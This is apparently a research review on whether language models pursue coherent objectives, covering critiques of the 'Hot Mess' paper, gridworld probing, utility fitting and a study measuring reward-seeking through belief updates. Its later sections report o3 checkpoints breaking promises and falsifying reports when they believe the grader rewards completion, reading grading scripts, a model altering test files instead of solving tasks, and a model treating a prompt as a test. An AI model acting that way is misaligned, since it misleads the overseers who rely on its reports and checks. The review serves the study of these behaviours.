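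RobertM (2026) makes a similar objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent despite almost never making a mistake, and RobertM sees no reason to conclude that such a model would not pursue goals coherently. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would differ from one run to the next. Consistent pursuit of a wrong objective would show up as bias.

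That reply is reasonable about wrong objectives. If most of a model's error is variance, it probably isn't steadily pursuing something that conflicts with the task. But we would expect the same result from a model that pursues the intended objective and makes random slips, so the result can't show that the model has no objective. In the discussion under RobertM's post, a member of the research team suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

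The findings matter for anyone applying IRL to these models because soft optimality uses a single β for every situation. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one on questions with two options. If it is right 95 per cent of the time on easy questions and 60 per cent on hard ones, β is about 1.47 for the easy questions and 0.20 for the hard ones. An analyst who assumed the same β for both would infer a much smaller difference in reward between right and wrong answers on the hard questions.

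### Larger models

If training pushed models towards one objective as they became more capable, we might expect larger models to make more consistent errors. The results are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. RobertM thinks the rise may be only noise, and notes that for Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

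Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their variance fell more slowly than their bias. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably. RobertM objects that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it has little to do with pursuing a wrong goal.

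The third piece of evidence is a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein counts the survey and the imitation experiment as two of three settings where intelligence and incoherence clearly rise together. However, only the remaining setting measures the errors of actual language models, and there, whether incoherence rises or falls with intelligence depends on how hard the questions are. These results give no good reason to expect larger models to be either more or less consistent in general. The most capable current models are also far stronger than any tested.

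### Mistakes that fit a mistaken map

A move that looks like a mistake may be sensible given the model's beliefs about its situation. Arghal and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, the open model that was drawn to a useless key in the earlier example. The model was given a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

The model's behaviour mostly fits a reward for reaching the goal. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to performance, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as drifting to the right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. But a reward for reaching the goal doesn't explain why, when a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

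Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to read from the model's activations what was in each square. The probe was right for about 70 to 75 per cent of squares, and on average it placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions. The researchers treated the result as the model's own map and worked out the best moves on it. On this map, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. An analyst who used only the real grid would have to explain those moves as random errors or odd preferences, but with the decoded map the same reward for reaching the goal could explain them.

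Some of these matches are probably due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a map with the goal in a random place would account for about half of all moves. The decoded map accounted for 88.4 per cent of the mistakes in grids with few walls, well above half, but only 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like grids. A useful comparison would be how many of the same mistakes a map decoded from a different grid accounts for.

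The real grid also predicted slightly more of the model's moves overall (about 87 per cent on average across grid sizes) than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues suggest the decoded map did worse because they reduced a blurred estimate of each position to a single square. When they allowed up to ten candidate squares for the agent and the goal, the decoded map matched more moves than the real grid did. However, more candidates also make more moves count as optimal, so the match would have improved somewhat anyway.

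The activations also contained information about future moves. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5 per cent of the time afterwards. Longer plans were harder to predict. The best probe got all of the next five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance.

This would support the mechanism claim if changing the map changed the model's moves. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The Sokoban experiments provide stronger evidence because researchers could redirect a box by editing the plan they had decoded.

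### Utilities fitted to choices

If a language model has one objective, the same utility function should describe its choices no matter how an analyst asks about them. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' stated choices, while Khan and colleagues found that such choices are unstable.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose a model ranks ten outcomes consistently under one wording of a question, and just as consistently in exactly the opposite order under another. A utility fits the choices within each wording perfectly, but if the analyst mixes the two wordings equally, the model appears indifferent between all ten outcomes. One utility can cover both wordings only if it takes the wording as an input, just as the reward for the signal policy had to take the signal as an input. A good fit within one format therefore supports little more than an existence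 claim. To support the prediction claim, a utility fitted to one set of questions would have to predict the model's choices in other formats, and preferably the model's behavior when it has to act.

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) reports that language model agents, like image classifiers before them, pass the revealed-preference test for agents with costly attention. The paper concludes that the agents behave like Bayesian utility maximizers with limited attention. The experiments tested Llama, Mistral and ChatGPT models on tasks such as identifying hate speech and judging product quality.

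Part of this result follows from the agent's design. The language model only reads a text and answers a few fixed questions about it, such as whether a customer seemed satisfied. A separate program then uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the possible states and picks the action with the highest expected utility. It would be surprising if such a system failed a test for maximizing expected utility, and passing doesn't show whether the language model inside it has an objective.

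Jain and Krishnamurthy also apply the test to language models without the added program. This is more relevant, but as with the image classifiers, any reasonably accurate labeller can pass when the analyst is free to choose the utilities and the costs of attention. They motivate the approach by comparing limited attention in economics with self-attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each word affects the processing of others. This resemblance isn't evidence that the models maximize utility.

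*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews a wider range of such tests, including budget allocation, consumer choices and moral dilemmas. Language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Rawat recommends using the tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function. The classical theory also describes a shopper with a known budget and known prices, so researchers have to decide what counts as the budget when a model answers a prompt.

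Agents that act in realistic settings can be just as sensitive to presentation. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) describe their earlier experiments, in which they changed the prices, ratings and nudges on the pages where language model agents shopped online. The agents were far more sensitive than people to all of these. Their response to price could be part of a coherent objective, such as saving money, but a strong response to a nudge that contains no information about the product is harder to explain this way and looks more like a contextual heuristic. In other experiments, agents often relied on brittle heuristics that didn't always reduce their payoffs, so an analyst who looked only at the payoffs could have mistaken them for competent maximizers.

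### Opposite beliefs about the grader

The best evidence that some language models pursue an objective comes from changing their beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's outputs. The experiment resembles the devaluation test for rats. A model that writes code in a certain style out of habit should keep doing so after it learns that the grader prefers another style.

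The researchers made two copies of the same model. They trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style and another party prefers the opposite. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI model acting on it, so the copies could not simply imitate an example. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the basic measure is

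gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The conflict with another party is necessary because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. Without an explicit conflict, a model that cared only about users might follow the grader for a similar reason.

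Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognize such a prompt as a test. The researchers tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in one example the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the party each version was trained to please. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader.

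### Broken promises in o3

They then studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only with that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants tasks completed.

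| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second. For the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. Neither a fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means nor a fixed habit of keeping promises can explain this difference. A reward for the grader's approval predicts the late checkpoint's choice under both beliefs. In a second task, where the model could falsify a report, behavior again differed little between the two beliefs for the early checkpoint and a lot for the late one.

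The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw the documents. The belief that the grader rewards completion therefore changed its behaviour very little, and nearly all the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. This would make sense if the model already expected graders to reward completion. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often under both beliefs than it had before seeing the documents, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

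The same trend appeared in coding style, where neither option is better in itself. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions, then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew during training, while the gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed little. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb the documents better, which should have widened the other gaps too.

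Models that cheat for reward also responded more to the grader. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding problems until it learned to change the test files instead of solving the tasks. When the models chose between two ways of building a list in short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the cheating model had learned something more general than how to alter them. For a version of the open model Kimi K2.5 with similar training, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

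### How far the objective reaches

These results support the prediction claim more directly than a good fit to past behaviour does, because a simple objective predicts how behaviour changes when beliefs change. But they don't rule out every habit that could explain the same changes. A model might, for instance, have learned to adopt whatever it associates with graders, without considering what the grader's approval would bring. The o3 checkpoints sometimes went beyond such a habit. In up to a third of runs on tasks the researchers designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints searched for or read the grader itself, for example by opening a grading script.

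The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and other runs could differ. The growth was also much clearer on short Python tasks and the promise task than on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues can't say why. The models may seek reward less in those settings, or they may fail to recall the documents. Training on invented documents could also have had other side effects, which the researchers did not check for broadly.

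Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. In ordinary conversation, a model might follow rules of thumb about what satisfies users, but it might reason about graders when a task resembles its reinforcement learning environments. They also don't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Both would respond to the documents in the same way, but they might act differently once nobody was grading them.

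Evidence from newer models also suggests that reasoning about graders is common in some settings and absent in many others. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes showed signs of unspoken awareness of graders. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This effect on behaviour supports the mechanism claim for part of what the model does.

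Researchers could test whether a model pursues grader approval across situations by teaching it new beliefs about what graders reward, then observing its behaviour in both coding and ordinary conversation. If the beliefs changed its behaviour only in coding, a reward function for approval would need the type of task as an input, and an analyst would need another way to describe the model's behaviour in conversation.
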